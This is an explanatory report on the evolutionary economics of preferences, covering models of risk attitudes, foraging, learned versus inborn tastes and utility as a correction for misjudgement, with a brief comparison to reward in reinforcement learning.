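# Why evolved preferences differ from reproductive fitness: the economic models and what they imply for artificial rewards

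## Fitness, utility and natural selection as a designer

The evolutionary theory of preferences is a branch of economics that studies where preferences come from. It treats tastes as inherited traits, which spread or die out according to how many descendants their bearers leave. Most economists instead take tastes as given, lay down axioms about how a sensible person chooses, and work out what follows. Robson and Robalino (2025) call that approach "creationist" in their survey of the field, *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Since about 1990, theorists have used the evolutionary approach to explain appetite, temptation, impatience, envy and the way happiness fades. Engineers who must choose rewards for artificial learners face a similar problem.

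Only descendants count in natural selection, yet hardly any human want is a want for descendants. People want dinner, sleep, the good opinion of their neighbours and money this week rather than next year, and in rich countries many of them want only one or two children. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people have utility for anything else if successful descendants are "the currency of evolutionary success". In economics, a utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and the creature picks the available outcome with the highest value.

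### Fitness as long-run growth

An individual's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it can expect, adjusted for their quality, since a child too sickly to reproduce adds nothing to later generations. The economic models mostly work with types, where a type is everyone who shares some inherited disposition, such as a readiness to gamble. Over many generations, a type's fitness is the factor by which its numbers multiply each generation. A type that starts with one individual has 1,024 after ten generations if the factor is 2 and about 613 if it is 1.9, and the gap keeps widening. Theorists often use the logarithm of the factor, called the growth rate, which ranks types in the same order.

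No real population doubles every generation for long. Robson and Robalino point out that, as a matter of arithmetic, the average growth factor over the 1.8 million years of human evolutionary history must have been very close to 1. A type with a growth factor of 1.001 still displaces one with a factor of 0.999, only more slowly.

Now suppose that each member of a type leaves either 1 or 3 offspring and then dies, with the number decided by its own coin toss. Economists call this idiosyncratic risk, meaning luck that strikes individuals independently. In a population of a million, about half will leave 1 and half will leave 3, so the average is very close to 2 and the type almost exactly doubles each generation. A rival type whose members all leave exactly 2 offspring grows just as fast. Variation in individual luck doesn't affect growth, so selection favours the type with the highest expected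 number of offspring.

A creature selected to maximize its expected number of offspring can still avoid risk in food or money. Suppose that no food yields no offspring, one portion yields 1.5 on average and two portions yield 2, because the second portion helps less than the first. A coin toss between nothing and two portions provides the same average amount of food as a single sure portion, but it yields 1 expected offspring instead of 1.5. Selection therefore favors the type that takes the sure portion. The curve relating food to offspring acts as a utility function, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected value on that curve. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule, expected utility, from axioms in 1944. *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* (Robson, 1996) derived it from reproduction rates, provided that the environment stays fixed.

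### When everyone shares the same luck

If a single coin flip instead decides for the whole type, everyone leaves 3 offspring in a good generation and 1 in a bad one. This is aggregate risk, such as a drought or an epidemic brings. Each individual faces the same odds as before, but the type no longer doubles each generation. Over ten good and ten bad generations, its numbers grow by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049, compared with 2^20, or 1,048,576, under private coins. That is equivalent to growing by a factor of about 1.73 (the square root of 3) per generation instead of 2.

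When luck is shared, the relevant average is thus the geometric mean of the growth factors, and selection favours the type with the highest expected logarithm of offspring. Biologists recognised this long before economists did. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain. The example above shows part of this. Averaged over every possible run of the shared coin, the population after twenty generations is still 1,048,576 times its starting size, but the average is that high because of a few very lucky runs. A type needs at least 13 good generations out of 20 to reach it, which happens about 13 per cent of the time, and the chance of keeping up with the average shrinks towards zero over longer periods. If the bad outcome is zero offspring for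 everyone, a single bad generation ends the line. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* builds on this sensitivity to zeros to argue that a creature in a fluctuating environment does best if it gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants.

A creature with this history should be more averse to a shared gamble than to a private one with identical odds. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, calculate the difference in the simplest case. If u(c) is the expected offspring from consumption c, the standard measure of aversion to a private gamble is −u″(c)/u′(c), which reflects how sharply the curve bends. The measure for a shared gamble adds u′(c)/u(c), the proportional gain in offspring per unit of extra consumption, which is always positive. Heller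 and Nehama express the same result with two utility functions over offspring, logarithmic for shared risk and linear for private risk.

The result departs from ordinary expected utility, in which a person cares only about the odds of her own outcomes. Here other people's outcomes matter too, even without altruism, because they affect a type's share of the population. Having three offspring leaves that share unchanged in a generation when everyone has three, but increases it when others have one.

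In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017), Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes found that the growth penalty for shared risk can vanish when births and deaths happen continuously. They describe shared fluctuations as changes in the rates of birth and death. A population that triples in a generation grows at a continuous rate of about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), and one that stands still grows at a rate of 0. Steady growth at the average of these rates, 0.55, multiplies the population by 1.73 a generation, the same as the shared coin does. Shared risk therefore doesn't slow growth compared with the average rate, though it slows growth considerably compared with the average factor, which is 2. Robson and Samuelson observe that the two models describe the same gambles and differ only in the safe alternative used for comparison.

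Which comparison applies depends at least partly on biology. If birth and death rates are the same at every age, shared fluctuations in those rates are neutral. But humans cannot reproduce until years after birth, and Robson and Samuelson show that this delay is enough to make shared fluctuations in fertility harmful again. They also find that rare shared shocks to fertility slow growth when they fall on the old and speed it up when they fall on the young, while rare shared shocks to mortality speed it up at any age. Greater aversion to shared risk is therefore the usual prediction, but not a universal one.

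Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested this in a 2024 experiment that Robson and Robalino describe. A subject stacks up to 50 boxes, and a laser then fires at a random height. If it passes above the stack, she earns money for every box, and if it hits, she earns nothing. A subject indifferent to risk would stack 25, but subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. In a second version, the subject's choice also fixed the stacks of 30 other people, all facing the same laser. Subjects became more cautious, although their own odds were unchanged. They may have disliked gambling with other people's money, so in a third version each subject chose only for herself while sharing the laser with 30 others, and the extra caution remained. The extra caution disappeared when the experimenters hung her stack from the ceiling, so that she tended to win when the others lost.

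The pattern fits the theory's prediction, but the effect is small. The fitted risk parameter of 0.738 drops by 0.0118, about as much as it differs between men and women. The experiment also differs from the model, because thirty strangers are a negligible part of any population and their luck should hardly affect its long-run growth. Robson and Robalino suppose that selection produced a rule of thumb that people also apply to small groups. That may be right, but the experiment cannot show whether the rule evolved or was learned.

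### Selection as principal, individual as agent

Growth rates determine which preferences win, but they don't explain why those preferences are for things like food rather than for descendants. To explain that, economists borrow the principal-agent model from the theory of the firm. An owner, the principal, hires a manager, the agent, who knows the daily business. The owner sees little beyond the profits, and so writes a contract that gives the manager reason to pursue them. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, credits Ken Binmore with applying this model to evolution in 1994. Nature is the principal, the individual is the agent, and the utility function takes the place of the contract.

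Many generations of ancestors have in effect tested whether a varied diet is good for the body, which no individual lives long enough to learn from her own children. This is ancestral information. The living individual also has local information that her ancestors lacked, such as where the berries are this morning. A utility function combines the two by fixing what is worth having and leaving the individual to work out how to get it. Robson thought this arrangement most useful where the choices are new.

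Unlike a manager, who may want an easy afternoon, nature's agent has no prior purposes, so the analogy lacks the conflict of interest that much of contract theory concerns. Robson notes how much control nature has as principal, since it could prescribe actions or give the agent any utilities. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that if the individual's goals still differ from fitness, the reason must lie in what the individual does not know. An agent who fully understood how the world works would do best with utility for descendants alone.

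Selection "choosing" a utility function is shorthand for differential reproduction. As Robson and Samuelson say, evolution "does not purposefully design agents". Random mutations produce individuals with slightly different utility functions. These lead to different choices and so to different growth rates, and the fastest-growing type ends up as nearly the whole population. In the coin example, the two types have growth factors of 2 and 1.73. If the faster one starts as 1 per cent of the population, it will typically reach half after about 32 generations and 99 per cent after about 64. Similarly, "evolution knows that fat is nourishing" means that fat has been nourishing for long enough that types with a taste for it have displaced types without one.

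Treating natural selection as a designer is a safe shorthand only under three conditions. The environment must stay stable long enough for types that reproduce more slowly to dwindle. The success of a preference must not depend on how many others share it, or the best preference would keep changing as the population changed. And a series of small mutations, each an improvement on the last, must be able to reach the best available utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels check that their model meets the last two conditions. If a model does not meet them, its "optimal" utility function may be one that no population would ever reach.

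### Three meanings of utility

Selection acts on behavior, so a creature with hard-wired responses would leave as many descendants as one that weighs utilities, if both made the same choices. Robson and Samuelson note that an observer could still ascribe a utility function to the hard-wired creature. This raises the question of what the models describe. Robson and Samuelson distinguish three answers, which Robson and Robalino set out in their survey.

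Representational utility only describes choices. We can describe a moth that flies to a lamp as maximising its closeness to light without claiming anything about its brain. This has been the standard view in economics since the theory of revealed preference, under which economists infer a person's preferences from their choices.

Substantive utility is a measurable quantity in the brain that drives choice. The best evidence comes from a 2014 experiment by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz, who offered two monkeys gambles over fruit juice. They worked out each monkey's utility curve from the sure amounts of juice it would accept in place of the gambles. Then they gave the monkeys unexpected squirts of juice and recorded the firing of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The firing rates followed the curve closely. The experiment used only two monkeys, though,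 and neuroscientists still dispute whether dopamine mainly serves learning or desire. If utility is a firing rate, it is also noisy, and the noise leads to mistaken choices, which are impossible when utility is merely a description of what an animal chooses.

Hedonic utility is felt pleasure, as Jeremy Bentham understood it in the eighteenth century. The evidence for it is thinner. Pleasure seems to involve the brain's opioid receptors more than dopamine, but one experiment found that a meal releases the body's own opioids whether or not it tastes good, which makes it harder to interpret that release as enjoyment. In 2001 Robson assumed that utility was hedonic. The 2025 survey calls this interpretation tentative, and *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson, 2026), a monograph announced for the end of September, discusses the difficulties it raises for measuring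 welfare. The distinction between choice and pleasure matters in practice because a person may reliably choose one life over another yet enjoy both equally, and only the choice directly affects how many descendants she leaves.

### Reward and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner, improves by trial and error. At each step the learner observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Many learners also estimate the value of a situation, which is the total reward expected from that point on.

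Robson compares utility to the scores in Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Such a program can look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it scores the pieces and the position, using weights that a programmer might fit to the results of many complete games. In reinforcement learning terms, a win is the reward and the score is an estimate of value. A designer who rewards the learner directly for capturing pieces has changed the reward itself. Intrinsic reward is the engineering term for reward given for something other than the final objective, such as reaching an unfamiliar situation.

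The designer of a learner resembles the principal in Binmore's picture, except that the designer is a person with purposes and some foresight. Reward also adjusts a single learner during training, whereas fitness operates across lifetimes through differences in reproduction. Reward, the number used to make those adjustments, is also distinct from utility, which is whatever the creature's choices maximise. These definitions do not settle whether a trained program comes to choose as though it valued its reward.

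## Choosing among unfamiliar food sources: why a creature has goals at all

Suppose the best place to find berries moves every few years, as streams shift and bushes die. Selection needs many generations to change an inherited habit, so a creature born with the habit of going to the valley will often go to the wrong place. A creature that wants berries and can see where they grow will go wherever they are. In Robson and Robalino's small model of this comparison, a forager does best with a fixed goal and a free choice of how to pursue it.

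### A fixed goal and a free choice of site

The forager chooses which food to look for and where to look for it. Each pairing of a food with a site has its own probability of yielding one unit per attempt. She makes so many small attempts that luck averages out, so a probability of 0.6 means that she collects 0.6 units for each unit of time she spends there. She can also divide her time among the foods. Her offspring then arrive at the rate

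λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …),

where π₁ is the share of her time that she gives to the first food and p₁ is the probability of finding it at the site she has picked. Robson and Robalino require only that more of any food raises λ.

If the probabilities never changed, the forager would not need goals. Selection would favour reflexes that sent her to the best site for each food and split her time in the best proportions. But the probabilities are local and change too quickly for selection to act on them. The function λ stays the same for much longer, because it describes how a body turns food into offspring. Robson and Robalino therefore propose a forager whose utility function is λ and who chooses sites and hours to maximise it. She immediately makes the choices that selection would eventually have produced if the current probabilities had lasted for ever.

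Some invented numbers show how much this is worth. Let the foods be berries and nuts, let the sites be a valley and a hill, and let λ be the square root of the berries collected plus the square root of the nuts. Square roots flatten as they rise, so a mixed diet beats the same quantity of a single food. Dry and wet years are equally common, with these probabilities of finding food:

| | Valley | Hill |
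|---|---|---|
| Berries, dry year | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Nuts, dry year | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Berries, wet year | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Nuts, wet year | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In a dry year, a forager with λ as her utility function picks berries in the valley and nuts on the hill. She spends two-thirds of her time on berries, because at that split an extra hour on either food adds the same amount to λ. She collects 0.4 of berries and 0.1 of nuts, so λ is about 0.95. In a wet year, she picks berries on the hill and nuts in the valley, spends two-thirds of her time on nuts, and again reaches about 0.95.

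A creature with the dry-year behaviour built in also gets 0.95 in dry years, but only 0.52 in wet ones. The best fixed rule with one site for each food is to stay in the valley and split the time equally, which gives 0.77 every year. The forager who chooses leaves about 23 per cent more offspring than a creature following this rule. If her type starts as 1 per cent of the population, it reaches half in about 22 generations.

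Knowing the odds doesn't help much without the right goal. A forager who knows every probability but values all food alike gathers only berries in dry years and only nuts in wet years. She collects 0.6 units in total, more than the better forager's 0.5, but her λ is only 0.77, about the same as under the fixed rule. In this example, an inherited taste for a mixed diet matters as much as knowledge of the sites.

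A creature with a long enough list of reflexes could choose as well as one with a utility function. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe an automaton with the correct action built in for every local circumstance. In the example, the automaton needs only two instructions, one for dry years and one for wet. With many sites whose odds vary freely, the list becomes immense, and Rayo and Robson speculate that a creature able to infer the best action is more efficient.

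In Robson's simple example, if selection had to fix a creature's preference between every two foods, it would need to fix 45 preferences for 10 foods and 4,950 for 100. If the creature can compare values, selection needs to fix only one value per food.

### Learning the odds without beliefs

So far the forager has known the probabilities. A real forager doesn't start out knowing them, but Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, shows that she can learn to choose without forming any beliefs about probability. He uses a two-armed bandit, a repeated choice between two options with unknown odds. Each choice brings some amount of food, and each amount of food has an expected rate of producing offspring, a relation Robson calls the biological utility function. The forager keeps track of food rather than offspring, because offspring arrive too rarely for her to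 learn much from them.

The forager tries the two options in turn and keeps a running total of the difference in utility between them. Once one option leads by more than a preset amount, she chooses it from then on. Suppose that a hill always yields one portion, while a valley yields two portions half the time and otherwise nothing. As before, the utility of food is 0 for none, 1.5 for one portion and 2 for two. After each pair of visits, the hill's lead grows by 1.5 when the valley yields nothing and shrinks by 0.5 when it yields two portions, so on average it grows by 0.5. If she commits as soon as either site leads by 2, she needs about four visits to each and wrongly settles in the valley 1 time in 12. If she waits for a lead of 10, she needs about twenty visits to each but errs only about 1 time in 200,000.

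The rule works only if the forager uses the right utility function, because both sites yield one portion on average. If she tallied portions instead of utilities, neither site would tend to pull ahead, and she would end up in the valley half the time, however long she waited.

It also needs many trials. Robson assumes the number of choices is finite but large. Twenty visits to the worse site take up 40% of a life of fifty choices but only 0.4% of a life of five thousand. As the number of choices grows, the forager can wait for a larger lead before settling on a site, which makes mistakes rarer, and still spend a smaller share of her life on trials. In a short life, making mistakes rarer conflicts with keeping the trial period short, and the exact best strategy can be extremely complicated.

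In a 1978 experiment that Robson cites, John Krebs, Alex Kacelnik and Peter Taylor had great tits choose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate reward to learn the odds, and they came within 5 per cent of the highest payoff theoretically possible. So a small brain can cope with the problem, though the birds may not have used anything like Robson's rule.

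Robson also proves a converse. If any rule leads to the best choice for every possible distribution of food, a creature that follows it must choose as though it valued food by the biological utility function. For example, suppose the creature can have either one portion for certain or a gamble that yields two portions with probability q and otherwise nothing. With the values above, the options are equally good when 2q = 1.5, so q is 0.75. A creature that always chooses correctly must switch to the gamble when q passes 0.75, so it acts as though one portion is worth three-quarters as much as two. The values of other amounts can be found from other gambles in the same way. The proof requires the rule to work for every possible distribution, since a creature that only has to handle the few gambles its ancestors met can get by with a separate rule for each.

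### Whether specialised rules would do

Robson's case for utility therefore depends on how varied early humans' choices were. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson offers no evidence that early humans ever faced anything like a two-armed bandit. Robson also does not show that creatures with utility functions ever competed against pure automata.

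Vromen considers an alternative that Robson leaves out. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby believe the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, or modules, each of which handles one recurring problem, such as finding a mate or detecting a cheat. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues write of "fast and frugal heuristics", shortcuts that use few cues and little computation. Such a mechanism can be conditional, like "when the river is high, look for nuts in the valley". A set of them produces flexible behaviour without any general weighing of options, and in familiar situations it is faster and makes fewer errors than such weighing.

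In the example with berries and nuts, one heuristic for dry years and another for wet years would exactly match the forager with a utility function. Suppose a fire then empties the valley and leaves a 0.3 probability of finding each food on the hill. Either heuristic still sends the creature to the valley for one of its foods, and λ falls to 0.32. The forager with a utility function moves entirely to the hill and gets 0.77. Vromen grants that flexible choice might be worth the extra resources it requires in very unfamiliar environments. He and Robson disagree mostly about how often that was so, and neither measures it.

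The model also covers only some kinds of novelty. Robson and Robalino's forager meets familiar foods in unfamiliar places. Vromen notes that selection cannot have attached a utility to a food that has only just appeared, which leaves it unclear how a creature should value it. An inherited taste for a detectable quality, such as sweetness, would help only as long as sweet things remained nourishing.

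Vromen also thinks that Robson's rule requires too much memory. He proposes a simpler rule, under which a creature repeats its last choice if the satisfaction exceeded some threshold and otherwise switches. In the hill and valley example above, a threshold of 1 works because the forager leaves the valley after her first failure there and then stays on the hill permanently. With a threshold of 1.75, she leaves the hill after every visit but leaves the valley only after failures, so she makes two-thirds of her visits to the worse place, more than if she chose at random. Vromen concludes that a utility function alone doesn't guarantee success, and that Robson has really explained why intelligence is useful.

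Vromen is right about the first part, and Robson's result is about a utility function combined with a rule. Vromen's rule saves memory, but his forager still has goals, because she needs a built-in scale of satisfaction to compare with her threshold. The great tits also suggest that animals can keep better track than he supposes.

His objection to the converse is harder to answer, because a hard-wired creature would also pass Robson's test. Robson claims only that choices look as though they followed the utility function, so the objection doesn't affect the mathematics. But the mathematics cannot show that a creature represents goals in its brain. That requires evidence from the brain itself, such as the monkey recordings.

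Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, takes a position between the two. He argues that an animal benefits from representing the values of its options when its surroundings vary in ways that matter to it and when it can take many actions with different drawbacks and benefits. A thirsty animal that sees both a watering hole and a predator has to weigh the water against the danger somehow. But an animal may rank its foods in detail and still use a cruder method to switch between foraging and other activities. On this account, one creature can have both utility functions and specialised rules, which seems more plausible than a mind made wholly of either. Spurrett focuses more on rats and insects than on people, so his argument doesn't settle how much of human choice works this way.

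### Whether selection would get there

All these comparisons are between finished designs. *Kludged* (Ely, 2011) presents a model of evolution in which the better design may never arrive. A kludge, in this model, is a small adaptation that makes up for a basic flaw without removing it. When kludges accumulate, behaviour can remain suboptimal forever, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring.

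A forager might have a reflex to go to the valley. One mutation adds an exception for years when the river is high, and another adds an exception for smoke. Each exception increases the number of offspring, so it spreads. A creature redesigned to assign values to its options and compare them now has to outperform the reflex with all its exceptions, which becomes harder with each exception added. If the next redesign has a 1 in 4 chance of taking over, the one after it 1 in 8, then 1 in 16, and so on, the chance that any of them ever succeeds is at most one half, even with endless attempts.

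This threatens the last condition for treating selection as a designer, which is that small improvements can reach the best utility function. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that they do not model the evolutionary process and simply assume that nature can choose. Robson and Robalino's model of a forager likewise starts with the design problem already solved.

Evolution can do some of the work in small steps. Suppose that a forager already compares options by value, but her utility function gives nuts a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 is correct. With a weight of 0 she eats only berries, and λ is 0.77 in dry years and 0.55 in wet ones. At 0.5 it is 0.91 and 0.89, and at 1 it is 0.95 in both. Every increase up to 1 raises λ in both kinds of year, so tiny mutations can bring the weight to its correct value. Ely's argument is therefore more serious for the ability to compare options than for the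 tastes used in comparing them.

Stevens (2008) describes selection as a tinkerer that builds on earlier traits, yet still optimises behaviour given those traits and the trade-offs with other behaviours. On this view, economic models can still look for the best utility function, but only the best that a particular ancestry could reach, and the models rarely specify that ancestry. Spurrett observes that no organism represents the values of its options comprehensively and consistently, as an unconstrained design would.

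An apparent flaw is not always a kludge, however. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, an essay on a psychologist's book about the mind's defects, also lists adaptations that only look odd and trade-offs in which improving one feature worsens another. A forager who keeps returning to a poor site may be acting on an old reflex or checking whether the odds have changed. The early sampling by Krebs's great tits would have looked like a mistake to an observer who counted only their immediate rewards.

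## Wanting food and sex, not only offspring

A forager who likes berries and nuts will follow them from site to site. So would a forager who valued only her children, if she understood how food helps her raise them. She would eat, court and keep warm only for the sake of having and raising children. Economists have found three problems with relying on this kind of reasoning. The forager has too few children to learn from, she misreads the evidence about what leads to children, and she lacks information that only a long line of ancestors could gather.

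### Too few children to learn from

In an example from Robson and Robalino, a creature must settle on one of two options and has no reason to prefer either. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one. Option B yields two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. The creature tries each option once and keeps whichever produced more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie. A produces more when it yields two and B yields one, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. A tie also has probability 4/9, and the coin toss gives half of the ties to A. The creature therefore settles on A with probability 2/3 and wrongly settles on B with probability 1/3.

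A type with an inborn liking for A never makes this mistake. Its members have 5/3 offspring on average, whereas those who experiment and then settle have 14/9, because a third of them settle on B, which yields 4/3. The type that likes A therefore grows about 7 per cent faster per generation. If it starts as 1 per cent of the population, it reaches half in about 67 generations.

More trials would help, but the creature has too few offspring to run them. After five trials of each option, it has had at least ten offspring and still chooses wrongly 14 per cent of the time. In a population of steady size, a couple leaves two surviving children on average. That is why the forager in the previous section counted food rather than offspring. Robson observed in 2001 that inborn tastes like hers in effect replace one individual's experience with that of a great many.

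The argument is strongest for creatures that learn alone. A creature that could watch fifteen neighbours living by A and fifteen living by B, and copy the group with more offspring, would choose wrongly only about 3 per cent of the time. The inborn liking also helps only if A has been the better option for many generations and the creature can recognise it. Nor does the argument explain why selection should supply a liking rather than a belief. A creature that cared only about having offspring, but was born believing that A produces more of them, would choose just as well.

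### A taste that corrects a misjudgement

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that tastes evolve much more easily than beliefs. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour those whose diets best help them survive and reproduce, however complicated the chemistry. To get the same result through beliefs, people would have to evolve knowledge of vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those effects influence survival. Similarly, a small mutation can strengthen the desire for sex. A creature that cared only about having offspring would have to know that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time, and that the figure varies with the partner's age and health.

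In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent meets one opportunity, such as a chance to eat, and either accepts or rejects it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and has probability p if the agent accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between occasions. A rival guarding the food may lower p, and a drought that makes it dangerous to go without food may lower q. The agent sees only an imperfect signal of each probability and uses the same rule, φ, to turn both signals into estimates. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. Accepting adds utility y whatever happens afterwards, which we can think of as the pleasure of eating.

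Let Δ = p − q be the true advantage of accepting, and let δ be the agent's estimate of Δ. The agent accepts when δ + y > 0, but to maximize its fitness it should accept when Δ > 0.

Now suppose that y rises slightly. Agents who already accepted still accept, and agents who were firmly against still refuse. Only those whose estimate was just below −y change their choice. If accepting is good for them on average, the higher y produces more successes and spreads. The process stops when accepting is neither good nor bad on average for agents on the verge of indifference:

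E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

These agents put the advantage at −y when it is really zero, so they underestimate it by exactly y. The best taste for eating therefore equals the value that the agent misses when it is close to indifferent. (Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true advantage on average, so that small steps lead to the best y.)

It follows that y should be zero only if agents who judge the two options equal are right on average. An agent that interprets every signal correctly meets this condition. Its signals are imperfect, so it still makes mistakes, but no taste would reduce them. An agent that misreads its signals meets the condition only if its errors happen to cancel at the point of indifference, and Samuelson and Swinkels show that almost any small change in the circumstances would undo this coincidence.

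Eating can need to be pleasant even when the agent overrates it on average. Suppose that when the agent's estimate is δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. On a typical occasion the estimate is 0.6 and the true advantage is 0.4, so the agent overrates eating by 0.2. Making food slightly unpleasant would correct this average error, but an agent with an estimate of 0.6 eats either way. The taste matters when the estimate is between −0.2 and 0, because the agent would otherwise refuse food that is good for it. The true advantage is zero at an estimate of −0.2, so the best y is 0.2, which makes eating pleasant.

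If the true advantage averaged 0.1 + 0.1δ instead, the agent's estimate would be much less informative, and the best y would be 1. Since no estimate can fall below −1, the agent would always eat. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. A person is unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking would be better.

Selection cannot always improve choices by changing the rule φ instead, because in some cases no single rule would help. In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The other probability, q, is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise. With no taste for eating, the agent accepts whenever the first signal exceeds the second, and every rule that gives higher estimates to higher signals leads to the same choices. This agent succeeds 50 per cent of the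 time, no more often than one that always eats. When the agent takes the signals at face value, the best value of the taste, y, is 1/3, which raises the success rate to 52.5 per cent. An agent that knew to ignore the noise would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the taste closes a little less than half of the gap.

A separate rule for each kind of signal would solve this. Samuelson and Swinkels concede that real creatures have more than one rule, but argue that the rules are few compared with the situations a creature meets. An agent may need a taste even if its estimates of both options are correct on average. In another of their examples, where this is the case, both options succeed a quarter of the time, but when the agent judges them equal, accepting succeeds only about 18 per cent of the time. The best y is then about −0.06.

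The model also suggests which steps on the way to children should be pleasant in themselves. If people like sex and know that courtship leads to it, they need no separate taste for courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from the taste for sex that people are better at working out how to get sex than at working out its benefits. They then ask why a taste might depend on options a person turns down, which bears on temptation.

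### Whether pleasure follows fitness

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) argue that how pleasant something is can be related to how good it is for fitness, even if tastes make up for errors. They attribute the opposite view to the economists. They accept that utility fills the gap between the fitness a creature predicts and the fitness it gets, but argue that this gap may follow a pattern. If creatures underrate both the benefits of good acts and the harm of bad ones, good acts will end up pleasant and bad acts unpleasant.

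Korb and Brumley built a computer simulation in which agents on a grid choose between two acts and pass on their tastes, with small mutations, to their offspring. When agents underrated an act, those who liked it more had slightly more offspring. When they overrated it, those who liked it more had slightly fewer. When their predictions were accurate, there was no relation between liking an act and number of offspring. The correlations were tiny, about 0.012 in size, but they show that utility and fitness can be positively or negatively related.

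Samuelson and Swinkels do not really hold the view that Korb and Brumley attack. They say that acts with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility, and in the linear example above, raising the constant 0.1 raises the best y in proportion. The simulation also leaves out the problem that Samuelson and Swinkels' model addresses. Each act's chance of reproduction stays fixed throughout a run, and they note that selection then need only reward the better act. A liking much stronger than necessary does no harm when the odds never change. This may be why, in runs where only utility evolved, agents that began with accurate predictions still ended with an average utility of about 0.74 for the act, although there were no errors for utility to make up for.

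Korb and Brumley suggest that feelings evolved before prediction did, because feelings need neither memory nor learning. Creatures guided by feelings alone would have died out unless they liked what was good for them, and later improvements in prediction would have started from those likings. They call this argument speculative. In the runs where agents first underrated the act, the average liking reached 0.84 if utility evolved from the start and prediction began evolving later, but only 0.40 in the reverse order. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the liking also had less time to grow in the reverse order.

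### Ancestral and local information in one choice

Samuelson and Swinkels's agent succeeds less often than its signals would allow. Rayo and Robson ask when a taste can eliminate this shortfall. In their model, an individual chooses an action x, such as how long to gather some food. The individual's fitness w(x, σ) depends on the action and on a state σ, such as how much an hour of gathering adds to fitness. Nobody observes σ directly. Selection can build ancestral information about σ, represented by a signal s, into the utility function. The individual observes a local signal t but does not know s. Its utility function cannot refer to t, which rules out the automaton of the previous section. Let x*(s, t) be the action that maximises expected fitness given both signals.

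Their theorem gives a utility function that makes the individual choose x*(s, t) for every s and t:

U = w(x, σ) + α(x, s).

The individual's utility is fitness plus a taste α, which depends only on its action and the ancestral signal. Besides smoothness, the theorem assumes that higher values of either signal make higher values of σ more likely. Fitness must curve downwards as the action increases, so that there is a single best choice, and a higher σ must make an extra unit of the action more valuable. If the individual chooses several actions, more of one must not make an extra unit of another less valuable.

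With one action, the proof is short. For each x, some local signal would make x the best choice. An individual with that signal who did not know s would expect an extra unit of x to change its fitness by a certain amount, and selection sets the slope of α at x to cancel that amount exactly. Now take an individual with signal t. At x*(s, t), the slope of α cancels the change this individual expects, so it has no reason to choose a different x. At any smaller x, the slope cancels only what an individual with a lower signal would expect, so this individual gains by increasing x. At any larger x, it gains by decreasing x.

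Rayo and Robson also prove that utility for fitness alone is almost never best. For a given t, it leads to the right action for at most one value of s. They illustrate the extra term with mate choice. Nobody is born knowing that the compatibility of two people's immune systems affects their children's health, but people with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to each other.

The following example is not from Rayo and Robson, and its numbers were calculated for this report. Let fitness be σx − x²/2, where x is the amount of a food gathered. Each unit adds σ, but the loss x²/2 grows with x. Across many foods, σ follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The signals s and t each equal σ plus independent normal noise with variance 1.

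The best action is the expected value of σ. Given both signals, that is (s + t)/3, because the two signals and the overall average of zero get equal weight. This action gives an expected fitness of 1/3. An individual that values only fitness and knows only t chooses t/2 and gets 1/4. An individual that ignored its surroundings and acted on s alone would also get 1/4.

To find the missing taste, note that x is the best action when t equals 3x − s. An individual with that signal expects σ to be (3x − s)/2, so it expects an extra unit of x to add (3x − s)/2 − x, or (x − s)/2, to its fitness. The taste must cancel this, so its slope is (s − x)/2, and

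α = sx/2 − x²/4.

An individual with this taste maximises tx/2 − x²/2 + sx/2 − x²/4 by choosing x = (s + t)/3. Its expected fitness returns to 1/3, although it still doesn't know s. The added term, sx/2 − x²/4, is half of sx − x²/2, the fitness the action would bring if σ equalled s exactly. In slides from May 2012, Rayo and Robson derive a taste of the same form for a broader class of cases.

Take a food with s = 2 and t = 1. The individual expects σ to be 0.5, so if it cared only for fitness it would choose x = 0.5. The taste moves it to x = 1, which is the right choice because the two signals together put the expected value of σ at 1. By its own estimate, the individual gives up offspring for food, since it expects a fitness of 0.125 from x = 0.5 and 0 from x = 1. As in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the taste equals the value that the individual overlooks when it chooses. At x = 1, the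 taste adds 0.5 to the value of an extra unit, which is the amount by which the individual underestimates σ.

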